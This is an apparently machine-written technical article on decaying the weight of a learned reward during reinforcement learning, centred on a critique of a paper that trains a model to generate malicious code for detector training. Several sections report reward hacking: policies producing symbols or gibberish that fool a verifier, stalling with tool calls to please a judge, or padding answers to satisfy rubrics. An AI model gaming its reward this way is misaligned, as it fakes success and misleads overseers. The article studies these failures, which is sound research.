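# Decaying the weight of a learned reward during reinforcement learning

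## Learned rewards and the weight placed on them

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one, and is adjusted to earn more. In some training recipes, part of that reward is a score that a second trained model gives to the first model's output. Engineers multiply this score by a weight, and decaying the weight means lowering it as training proceeds. *Learning from Few Samples* (2025), a paper on training a language model to generate malicious code, decays the weight exponentially. The paper's stated reason is that the second model improves during training, so its scores could become excessively high and make the later stages of training unstable.

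The model in training is usually called the policy. It takes an input, such as a text prompt or the position of a robot's joints, and assigns a probability to each possible output. A learned reward is any reward that a trained model computes, and the reward weight, λ, is the number that multiplies it.

### The policy gradient

A policy gradient is the standard way to turn rewards into changes in the policy. The policy produces a batch of outputs, each output earns a reward, and the training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that outputs with better-than-expected rewards become more probable and the others less so. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common estimate of that adjustment. For whole outputs it reads:

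ĝ = average over the batch of [ A(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ]

Here x is the input, y is the output, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ assigns to y given x. ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. A(x, y) is the advantage, which is the reward for y minus the reward expected from this policy on x. Subtracting this expected reward, called a baseline, makes the updates less noisy without changing their average (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

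The reward enters the formula only as a number, so the program never has to differentiate through it. A test script can therefore supply the reward just as well as a neural network can. Doubling every reward, with everything else fixed, doubles the update.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a rule. For mathematics problems, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is a verifiable reward, and a programmer can build one for code from unit tests. The rule stays the same throughout training.

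Developers have no rule for scoring much of what people want from a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare outputs, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons to score new outputs. Developers often freeze the reward model while they train the policy, so a given output always gets the same score, but the policy may drift toward outputs unlike any the annotators compared. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained a language model for mathematics, warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. It also explores an iterative variant, in which the reward model is trained further on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of historical data, before policy training resumes.

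A discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether an output came from a set of reference examples or from the policy. The policy earns more reward when the discriminator rates its output as more likely to be a reference example. This requires a collection of good examples but no human grading. The policy's outputs change during training, though, and a discriminator trained on early outputs may be bad at detecting later ones. Engineers therefore often co-train the two, updating the discriminator as the policy trains. The same output may then earn a different reward later in training. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) uses a discriminator to reward a model that writes programs, and a single setting in its algorithm determines whether the discriminator stays frozen or trains along with the policy.

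### The objective and its weights

Most recipes combine the learned reward with something else. In a general form, policy training tries to maximise

J(θ) = B(θ) + λ · E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref)

B(θ) stands for whatever the engineers want apart from the learned reward. It may be the average of a verifiable reward or a negated supervised loss, which rises as the policy gives more probability to the reference examples. The middle term is the weight times the average of the learned reward r over inputs and the policy's outputs.

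At λ = 0, the learned reward has no effect. At a very large λ, the other two terms hardly matter, and the policy moves toward whatever r scores highest. Between those extremes, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the score. A weight of 0.5 on a score between 0 and 1 adds at most half a point, but the same weight on a score that reaches the hundreds can outweigh a pass-or-fail test. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common variant in which the weights sum to one. The total reward is λ times a bonus, such as one for exploring unfamiliar situations, plus (1 − λ) times the task reward. Lowering λ in that variant also raises the weight on the task reward, whereas in the objective above it does not change B.

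The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood at the start of training. For outputs drawn from the policy, it is the average of log(πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)), which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. According to Lambert, a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, while a smaller one lets it change more to increase reward. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04. Training on verifiable rewards now often omits the penalty, Lambert notes, so we can't assume that a recipe with a learned reward includes it.

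### PPO and GRPO

The policy gradient formula holds for outputs produced by the current policy. Producing them takes a lot of computation, so engineers would like to take several steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues observed that doing so with the plain formula often leads to destructively large updates. Their remedy, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each action's current probability with its probability when the batch was collected. Once that ratio leaves a narrow band (0.8 to 1.2 at their preferred setting) in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further no longer increases the objective.

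"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared training objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82. The objective with neither a clip nor a penalty averaged −0.39, an average lowered by one task on which it did far worse than random. PPO also relies on a value function, a learned estimate of future reward that supplies the baseline.

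For a language model the value function is typically another network of about the policy's own size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The policy answers the same prompt several times, 64 times in that paper, and the other answers provide the comparison:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose group normalisation is applied to four answers to one problem, which earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58. If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. Lambert treats this as a bias, though perhaps a useful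 one, since the problems that the policy rarely solves may be the most worth learning from. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

GRPO keeps PPO's clip but puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. The usual PPO recipe for language models instead subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token (a word piece that the model reads or writes).

### One round of co-training

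*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* first trains a program-writing policy on reference programs with ordinary supervised learning. Each round of reinforcement learning then begins with a prompt that has a reference program in the dataset, and the policy writes its own program for that prompt.

Suppose the discriminator gives the policy's program a score of 0.3, which is low because the program does not look much like the reference programs. The training code adds 0.3 to the reward at the program's last token. At every token, it also subtracts β times the log-ratio between the current policy and the starting model, which is the per-token KL penalty.

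PPO then turns these rewards into advantages and updates the policy's parameters so that programs with good scores become a little more likely. Finally, the discriminator takes a gradient step toward telling the reference program and the policy's program apart, and the next round starts with both updated models.

A recipe with a reward weight multiplies the 0.3 by λ before adding it to the rest of the reward. A decay schedule lowers λ from round to round. It does not scale down the discriminator's own training, even as the discriminator's output has less and less effect on the policy.

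### Origins

The contest between two models goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They trained a generator of images against a discriminator that tried to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their algorithm alternates a few discriminator steps (one, in their experiments) with one generator step. In theory, with models of unlimited capacity, the contest ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data exactly and the discriminator can do no better than give every image a probability of 1/2 of being real. They also warned that the generator can collapse onto a few outputs if it trains too long without updates to the discriminator. They trained the generator with gradients passed directly from the discriminator, not with reinforcement learning.

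Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the discriminator as a source of reward. Their policy controls a simulated body and learns from recordings of an expert. Each round updates the discriminator, then moves the policy toward behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. On most of the harder physics tasks, the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. The discriminator supplied the only signal about what to do, so its reward did not have to be weighted against a task reward.

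The need to choose a weight for a learned reward arose with adversarial motion priors. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) trained animated characters to carry out a task, such as dribbling a ball to a target, while moving like the performers in a set of motion clips. It added a hand-written task reward to a learned discriminator's score for style. Each had a weight of 0.5 on every task, fixed throughout training.

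Peng and colleagues describe adversarial reinforcement learning as "highly unstable", and they took several precautions that don't change the weight. They trained the discriminator to output 1 for real motion and −1 for the character's, then converted the output into a style reward between 0 and 1. Style can therefore add at most 0.5 to the reward at any time step, however accurate the discriminator becomes. They penalised steep discriminator gradients around the real clips, which they found crucial for stable training in their experiments. They also trained the discriminator on stored older motions as well as the newest ones, to keep it from overfitting to the latest batch.

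### Reward hacking

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, applied the method to a four-legged robot. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd and weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the task reward, for matching a commanded velocity, at 0.35. For comparison, they trained a policy on the task reward alone. With that policy, the simulated robot learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, which was too violent to try on the real robot.

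This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The reward measured speed but nothing else that makes a gait usable, and the simulator's imperfect physics allowed the policy to score well with an unusable gait.

In this case the hand-written reward was flawed and the learned reward corrected it, but the learned reward can easily be the flawed one. As Lambert stresses, a reward model is at best a proxy for what people want. A policy that optimises it hard enough will find behaviour that scores well but that people don't want. The effect of decaying λ therefore depends on which reward is flawed. A smaller λ weakens the incentive to exploit the learned reward, but it also weakens any restraint the learned reward places on exploiting something else. Decaying λ to zero on the robot would leave only the reward that produced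 the vibrating legs. This follows from the objective, but Escontrela and colleagues kept their weights fixed and did not test it.

The case for decay therefore depends on whether a learned reward that grows stronger during training destabilises the policy, and on whether shrinking its weight changes the final policy.

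## The decay schedule as its authors propose it

Ma, Liu and colleagues set out the decay schedule in two short passages of *Learning from Few Samples*, published in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Software that detects network attacks learns from examples of malicious code, and labelled examples are scarce. To give this software more examples, the authors wanted a language model that could generate them after training on about a thousand.

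### The training recipe

The policy is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code. The discriminator consists of BERT, an older language model that engineers mostly use to classify text, and two small networks, a classifier and a simulator. The classifier sorts code into benign, malicious and fake. The simulator turns random noise into vectors that imitate BERT's internal representation of real code. The classifier learns to put those vectors in the fake class, while the simulator learns to produce vectors that the classifier mistakes for real code.

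The adversarial training therefore takes place within the discriminator, and the policy is not one of the adversaries. The policy's outputs enter the discriminator's training as unlabelled examples, and no term in the loss trains the classifier to label them as fake. The reward is also unusual because it rises with r, the probability that the classifier assigns to the malicious class, rather than with the probability that the answer is a reference example.

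For a prompt x with a reference answer y_ref, and the policy's own answer y, the loss is

L = −log πθ(y_ref | x) − λ · log r(y)

Training lowers L. The term with y_ref is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the reference answer, which the authors include to keep the model from collapsing. The term with r falls as the classifier rates the policy's answer more likely to be malicious. At the paper's starting weight of 0.05, an answer with r = 0.1 adds about 0.115 to the loss and an answer with r = 0.9 adds about 0.005. The authors use the logarithm of r instead of r because they expect it to give smoother gradients. The loss has no KL penalty.

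Each round updates the policy and then the discriminator. A run has 20 rounds of 50 new answers each, so the discriminator scores only about 1,000 answers in all.

The paper's pseudocode leaves out the factor ∇θ log πθ(y | x), which the reward multiplies in a policy gradient, and differentiates −λ log r directly. But r comes from text that the policy has already written, so it is constant with respect to the policy's parameters, and its gradient is zero. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally would be training on the cross-entropy loss alone, and λ would have no effect. The paper does label the term a policy gradient, so the authors' code may well include the missing factor.

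### The formula and its values

The weight at epoch t is

λ(t) = α · θ^(t/T)

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and T is the total number of epochs, which is 20 here. α is the starting weight, and θ is a decay coefficient between 0 and 1. The paper also uses θ for the policy's parameters, which are unrelated. Each epoch multiplies the weight by the same factor, θ^(1/T), so the decay is exponential. When t reaches T, the exponent t/T is 1, so the weight ends at αθ rather than zero. With more epochs, the weight decays more slowly but ends at the same value.

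*Learning from Few Samples* sets θ to 0.9. It also sets ε to 0.05, but ε does not occur in the formula and evidently stands for α. However, the text describes θ as a coefficient "per round", which suggests a steeper schedule in which the weight falls by a tenth every epoch. The table gives both versions.

| Training completed | Epoch | λ by the printed formula, 0.05 × 0.9^(t/20) | λ if 0.9 applies every epoch, 0.05 × 0.9^t |
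|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.0487 | 0.0295 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.0474 | 0.0174 |
| 75% | 15 | 0.0462 | 0.0103 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.0450 | 0.0061 |

Under the printed formula, the weight falls by only about half a percent per epoch and 10% over the whole run. An 11% rise in the score would cancel that 10% loss. Under the per-epoch version, the weight falls by 88% over the run. It is unclear from the paper which version the authors ran.

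### The authors' reasoning

The authors argue that as the discriminator improves, its scores become excessively high, which makes late training unstable. They conclude that the policy should rely on the discriminator early, when its feedback helps the policy learn quickly, and less later, so that training converges.

The authors measured only the improvement in the discriminator, plotting its accuracy as it gradually rises over the training epochs. They assert the remaining steps without measuring them. The paper has no plot of the reward and describes no run that became unstable because scores were too high. It is not obvious what score would be too high, since the logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, or whether a better discriminator raises the score at all.

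The schedule gives the discriminator the most influence in the first epochs, when it has few labelled examples and is therefore probably at its least reliable.

### Results

The authors tested the policy on 100 held-out prompts. Another language model, Qwen2.5-Turbo, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for adherence to the prompt, complexity, effectiveness and correctness. The authors compared models before and after the full method, using models that started with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning.

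| Examples used for fine-tuning | Score before the full method | Score after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.58 | 5.64 |
| 1,000 | 5.275 | 5.74 |
| 2,000 | 6.35 | 6.40 |

The score rises in every row, but two of the three gains are tiny. An average gain of 0.05 over 100 prompts is five points in total, which a single answer rising from 3 to 8 would produce. The gain with 1,000 examples is much larger, at 0.465, but part of it only reverses a drop caused by fine-tuning on those examples.

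The two columns differ in the amount of supervised training as well as in the learned reward. The fine-tuned models had two rounds of supervised training. The full method starts from them and adds 20 more rounds with the cross-entropy loss active throughout, so extra supervised training may account for some of the gain.

An appendix gives a second set of scores, roughly one and a half points higher, for what appear to be the same models. The untouched model scores 7.11, the model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples scores 7.02, and the model trained with the full method scores 7.136. The paper does not explain why these scores are higher. In this set, the full method beats the untouched model by 0.026.

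In that appendix, the policy that the authors trained on the learned reward alone scored 6.558, the worst of the four. Its outputs were malicious but often strayed from what the prompt asked for, which is unsurprising because the classifier scores the answer without the prompt as input. The authors responded to this mild reward hacking by adding the cross-entropy loss. The only failure they observed is therefore a reason for the anchor, and they do not connect it with the discriminator getting stronger.

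The authors also tested plain reinforcement learning and versions of the method with two other kinds of detector, again using 1,000 training examples. With Qwen2.5-Coder, these alternatives scored between 5.35 and 5.46, against 5.74 for the full method. With Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model from Meta, they scored between 4.28 and 4.60, against 5.23.

The remaining experiments concern detection, the purpose of the project. An existing commercial detector flagged 997 of 1,000 generated samples. In a test with little data, the authors trained a BERT detector on 600 samples, then added 300 generated ones, which raised its accuracy from 75% to 95.75%. The detector was weak before this addition, since its 75% accuracy, 100% recall and 75% precision imply that it labelled every test sample malicious.

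Simpler detectors with 4,000 training samples mostly gained less. With 2,000 generated samples added, a convolutional network's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.0% and a decision tree's from 91.7% to 92.0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier's stayed at 80.7%. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, improved much more, from 82.8% to 93.0%. The co-trained discriminator reached a recall of 99.9%, compared with 99.4% for the best published system in the comparison, though recall does not account for false alarms.

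### The one run without the decay

All of these experiments test the method as a whole. The authors examined the schedule separately only in an ablation study, where they removed one component at a time and retrained with 1,000 examples. One of the eight variants has "no adaptive reward weight".

*Learning from Few Samples* reports that every variant scored below the full model's 5.74, and that the variant without a discriminator had the largest drop. Such a large drop suggests that the code did pass a learning signal from the discriminator to the policy, unless the drop is noise. The text gives no score for the variant without the decay and does not list the decay among the components it singles out as notable.

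The paper also does not say what weight replaced the schedule, which makes the result hard to interpret. If λ stayed at 0.05, the printed formula implies that the weights in the two runs were never more than about 11% apart, and any difference in the scores would more likely be noise than an effect of the decay. If the weight was removed altogether, which amounts to λ = 1, the learned reward counted at least 20 times as much as in the full model, and the comparison tests the size of the weight rather than its decline. A constant 0.05 would be a reasonable control only under the steeper per-epoch schedule.

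The authors report no repeated runs with different random seeds and no error bars. The only training curve they show is for the discriminator's accuracy. A reader cannot tell from the paper whether training was unstable without the decay, or whether the decay made it more stable.

### Other reasons for lowering the weight

The closest parallels in the literature lower the weight on a learned signal for different reasons. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, lowered it because they had observed reward hacking. They trained a language model to edit film trailers over many turns, using tools to inspect and edit footage. The model received an outcome reward for the finished edit. A second language model also judged each turn, and its judgement was added to the policy's advantage with a weight of 0.5.

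When the weight stayed fixed, the judge's rewards kept rising while the outcome reward fell after the 30th of 50 updates. The policy had learned to keep gathering evidence and calling tools, which the judge rewarded. It used up its budget before delivering anything in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for a policy trained on the outcome reward alone. The authors then tried a schedule that held the weight at 0.5 until update 20 and reduced it to zero by update 30. The share of unfinished attempts fell to 6.2%. The average task score was 0.447 with the decay, 0.334 with the fixed weight and 0.413 with no judge.

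Zhao and colleagues provide much better evidence for a decay schedule than *Learning from Few Samples* does, because they include a fixed-weight control and describe the failure in detail. However, their results support decay for a different reason. The policy got better at getting high scores from the judge, but the judge was an off-the-shelf model that did not change during training, so it did not get stronger. They also normalised the judge's scores across attempts at the same task, so a uniform rise in the scores would have cancelled out. They chose the decay window after seeing the curves from the fixed-weight run. They evaluated each final model four times, which averages out noise in the evaluation but not differences between training runs.

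*From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) trains simulated robots using a reward derived from a network that learns to predict how easily a robot can get from one state to another. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the policy, so the reward changes along the way. The weight on this reward starts at zero, rises linearly to its full value, stays there for a while and then declines linearly to zero.

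The weight starts at zero because the network has seen little of the environment and its predictions are still unreliable, whereas *Learning from Few Samples* treats an inexperienced discriminator in the opposite way. The learned reward changes which policy is optimal, so the authors phase it out at the end to return training to the original task, not because the network has become too strong. They handle the scale of the scores separately, by training the network on targets between 0 and 1. Adding the reward generally helped, for example raising one method's success rate in a U-shaped maze from 0.72 to 0.87. That result compares robots with and without the learned reward, so it does not isolate the effect of the decline.

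*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) decays the weight on guidance from a teacher model for a similar reason. Continuing to imitate the teacher hinders further gains in reward.

### Schedules that run the other way

Several papers raise the weight on a discriminator as training proceeds. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) increases it exponentially. The agents imitate their own past behaviour, which improves over time, so the authors reason that imitation should carry more weight later in training.

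*Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) uses an exponential decay, but applies it to the weight on behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions directly. As this weight falls from 1 to 0, the weight on the adversarial loss, which comes from a discriminator, rises from 0 to 1. Cloning quickly gets the policy past random behaviour, which gives the discriminator better data to learn from. The adversarial method then gives better final performance.

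*Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) also addresses late deterioration. Its discriminator compares each new sample with the generator's earlier ones. The method rewards improvement more heavily at the start and punishes worse samples more heavily later, to avoid a decline in performance. The paper offers this as an intuition. The schedule changes the balance between reward and punishment but does not shrink the discriminator's influence.

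*Decoupled Generative Modeling for Human-Object Interaction Synthesis* (2025), a paper on generating human motion, conflicts most directly with this schedule. Its rule varies the adversarial weight between 0.01 and 0.05, raising it when the discriminator becomes too strong, so that fooling the discriminator counts for more in the generator's training, and lowering it when the discriminator's influence weakens. This adaptive rule gave more stable convergence than fixed weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, and the best results across the paper's metrics. The experiment did not include a steadily decaying weight.

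*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) agrees with *Learning from Few Samples* that co-training can destabilise a policy, but attributes the instability to the reward changing as the discriminator updates. It warns that a discriminator that improves too quickly could leave the policy with "vanishing or uninformative gradients", a problem of too little signal rather than overly high scores.

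## Whether a stronger discriminator inflates the reward

*Learning from Few Samples* warns of inflation, where outputs earn higher scores than they deserve. This is one of four distinct problems that a learned reward can cause. Flatness means nearly all of the policy's outputs earn the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Noise means the scores contain errors that vary from one output to the next. Non-stationarity means the same output earns different scores at different times because the model that computes the reward has changed.

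Any of the four can make training go badly, and the policy's performance curve may look much the same in each case. Only inflation fits the stated reason for the decay, but mathematically, an improving discriminator should mostly flatten the reward.

### The optimal discriminator

Suppose a discriminator trains on equal numbers of reference examples and policy outputs. Let ρ(y) be the probability of the output y in the reference data, and π(y) the probability that the policy produces it. The discriminator gives y a score D(y) between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that y is a reference example. Standard classifier training chooses D to maximise the sum, over all outputs, of

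ρ(y) · log D(y) + π(y) · log(1 − D(y))

The ρ term favours high scores for outputs that are common in the reference data. The π term favours low scores for outputs that the policy often produces. A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose D(y) separately for each y, and the best choice is where the derivative is zero, which means ρ(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)). Solving for D gives the optimal discriminator, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived for their image generators:

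D*(y) = ρ(y) / (ρ(y) + π(y))

D* is 0.5 when an output y is equally common in both sources. It is 0.01 when the policy produces y 99 times as often as y occurs in the reference data, and 0.99 when that ratio is reversed.

*The Score-Difference Flow for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2023) cautions that discriminators are almost never optimal in practice, although analyses of adversarial training often assume they are. The formula for an optimal discriminator is still useful because it describes the limit that a discriminator approaches as it improves.

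A stronger discriminator can give a policy's programs lower scores. For example, a policy might use a stock comment 99 times as often as the reference programmers do. A discriminator that has learned nothing gives every program about 0.5. As it learns to recognise the comment, its score for programs that contain it falls toward 0.01.

### Four reward formulas

Engineers rarely use D itself as the reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compares several functions of D, including log D, −log(1 − D) and the logit, log D − log(1 − D). For the optimal discriminator, the logit equals log ρ(y) − log π(y). The table gives the value of each reward for an output that the discriminator cannot classify, one that it detects, and one that it mistakes for a reference example.

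| Reward | Unsure, D = 0.5 | Detected, D = 0.01 | Taken for a reference example, D = 0.99 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| log D | −0.69 | −4.6 | −0.01 | no lower limit, at most 0 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 0.01 | 4.6 | at least 0, no upper limit |
| Logit | 0 | −4.6 | 4.6 | no limit either way |

All four rewards rise with D, so they all fall when the discriminator learns to recognize an output as generated. Only −log(1 − D) and the logit have no upper bound, and even they grow slowly. D has to exceed 0.9999 for −log(1 − D) to reach 10.

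A discriminator can give a score of 0.99 for two reasons. The score may be correct, meaning that the output is much more common in the reference data than among the policy's outputs. The policy should then produce it more often, and as it does, π(y) rises and D* falls back toward 0.5. Alternatively, the score may be wrong because the policy has found an output that the discriminator misclassifies. A very high score of this kind is a sign of a weak discriminator, and training the discriminator further on that output would lower the score.

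The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the average reward. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logit of the optimal discriminator is −KL(π ‖ ρ), an identity that *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives with the sign reversed. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is at most 0. The reward −log(1 − D*) equals log((ρ + π)/π). The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and (ρ + π)/π averages at most 2 over the policy's outputs, so this reward averages at most log 2, or 0.69. Similar steps give upper limits of 0.5 for D and −0.69 for log D. These limits are the values in the table's D = 0.5 column, and the policy reaches them only if it matches the reference data exactly.

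An optimal discriminator therefore cannot inflate the average reward. Improving the discriminator can raise the scores of outputs it previously scored too low, but the ceilings still apply as it approaches the optimum. If the reward rises steadily during co-training, the likely explanations are that the policy has become better at imitating the reference data or that the discriminator has not kept up with changes in the policy.

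Orsini and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that very large scores are not a common problem. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks with randomly chosen settings, including whether to clip rewards beyond a threshold. Clipping should have helped if large scores often disrupted training, but it brought only small gains when the reward was −log(1 − D) and none when it was log D or the logit.

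Clipping did help significantly with another reward, FAIRL, which is −h · e^h, where h is the logit. At D = 0.99 this is about −455. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such extreme values explain why FAIRL performed much worse than the other rewards. Extreme values can therefore do harm, but FAIRL's come from the exponential in its formula.

They also found that the general level of the reward can matter even if it doesn't reflect quality. In five of the tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over or drops what it is holding. A reward that is always positive, such as −log(1 − D), encourages the policy to prolong the episode, while one that is always negative, such as log D, encourages it to finish quickly. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) often did best and log D worst, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers used a technique that removes these incentives. A uniform rise in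 scores could therefore change behaviour in such tasks, but it would not do so where each output receives one score at the end and the training code subtracts an up-to-date average.

### Scores for a different property

The formula for D* does not apply directly to *Learning from Few Samples*, because the paper's reward depends on r, the probability that an answer is malicious. If an answer is malicious, a better classifier will be more confident of it, and r may rise from 0.6 to 0.99. The paper's reasoning is sound to the extent that a better classifier can raise the score.

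However, the reward is log r, so this rise only moves it from −0.51 to −0.01, just below its maximum of zero. In a policy gradient without a baseline, the reward multiplies the update, so high scores shrink the learned reward's contribution to the update even if λ stays constant.

The reward is large in magnitude when r is close to 0. At r = 0.0001 it is −9.2, and it has no lower limit. If this reward did destabilise late training, a more plausible cause would be a confident classifier giving very low scores to answers that aren't malicious.

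### Inflation when the policy finds a flaw

Learned rewards sometimes give credit to bad outputs, and the problem can get worse late in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this on mathematics problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with GRPO. A rule-based checker first compared each answer with the correct one. If it found no match, a second language model, the verifier, decided whether the two were equivalent.

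The researchers fine-tuned a verifier to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it to train a policy. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check.

The training reward and GPT-4o's grades agreed until about iteration 450. The training reward then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply toward the end of the run. The policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6 across six benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for training with an off-the-shelf verifier and 55.0 with the rules alone.

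The verifier stayed frozen during the run, so the scores rose because the policy changed, not because the verifier got stronger. The result is therefore not evidence for the decay schedule's rationale, even though the more accurate verifier produced the inflated reward.

The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers but not consistently harder to fool. When Huang and colleagues tested it on deliberately deceptive answers, prefixes that vouched for the answer fooled it 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7% for the same model before fine-tuning. Empty symbols also fooled it more often (29.5%, up from 23.6%), but gibberish did so less often (10.6%, down from 20.8%). The original model was therefore exploitable too, even though no hacking appeared when it served as the verifier in training. The researchers suspect that their policy was not capable enough to find the original model's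 flaws.

They also trained with xVerify-3B-Ia, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. It was more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, and it almost never accepted the deceptive answers. The gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed below 0.004 and did not grow, so a verifier that was stronger in both respects did not inflate the reward.

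Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak verifier with a strong one more directly. Their policy answered medical and scientific questions, each with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A verifier decided which criteria the answer met. On the medical questions, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1%.

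Every 25 iterations, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier during training | Medical: newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Science: newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
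| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

For the policy trained with the weak verifier, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

The strong verifier did not eliminate reward hacking, partly because a policy can also exploit the rubric. After the policy trained with this verifier on the medical questions, judges who used the rubrics preferred it to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but wordier and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted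 content, and a better verifier cannot supply penalties that the rubric lacks.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained one policy per setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also kept their verifiers frozen, and neither they nor Huang and colleagues tested a verifier that improves alongside the policy. But both found inflation when the policy could exploit the verifier's mistakes, and less of it when the verifier was harder to exploit. Both studies used bounded rewards, so giving wrong answers full marks is enough to cause inflation, even without very large scores.

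### Flat rewards

A discriminator that detects every output causes a different problem. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) studied image generators whose outputs and real images occupy separate regions of the space of possible images, or only thin slices of it. Thin slices are expected because a generator that starts from a short list of random numbers cannot fill a space with many more dimensions (*GAN3 blog*, course notes, 2021).

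Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a perfect discriminator exists under these conditions. It classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is zero at every real or generated image. A generator that learns from that gradient gets no information about how to improve.

Generators often use a different loss, −log D, to avoid the vanishing gradient. According to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), Arjovsky and Bottou proved that this loss makes updates highly unstable. The theory thus connects strong discriminators with instability, but it concerns generated images with scores near zero, the opposite of the excessively high scores that *Learning from Few Samples* describes.

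Reinforcement learning does not use the discriminator's gradient, so the policy can still learn from a perfect discriminator if the policy's outputs earn different scores. If they all earn the same score c, the average update is c times the average of ∇θ log πθ(y | x). That average is always zero because the output probabilities must sum to 1, so the average update is zero for any value of c.

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a discriminator reaches this point. They used adversarial motion priors to train a simulated humanoid to walk like the performers in 74 motion clips. After 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples of experience, they froze the policy and retrained the discriminator to tell the policy's motions from the clips. Each time, the discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations, and its predictions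 for the policy's motions rapidly dropped to zero.

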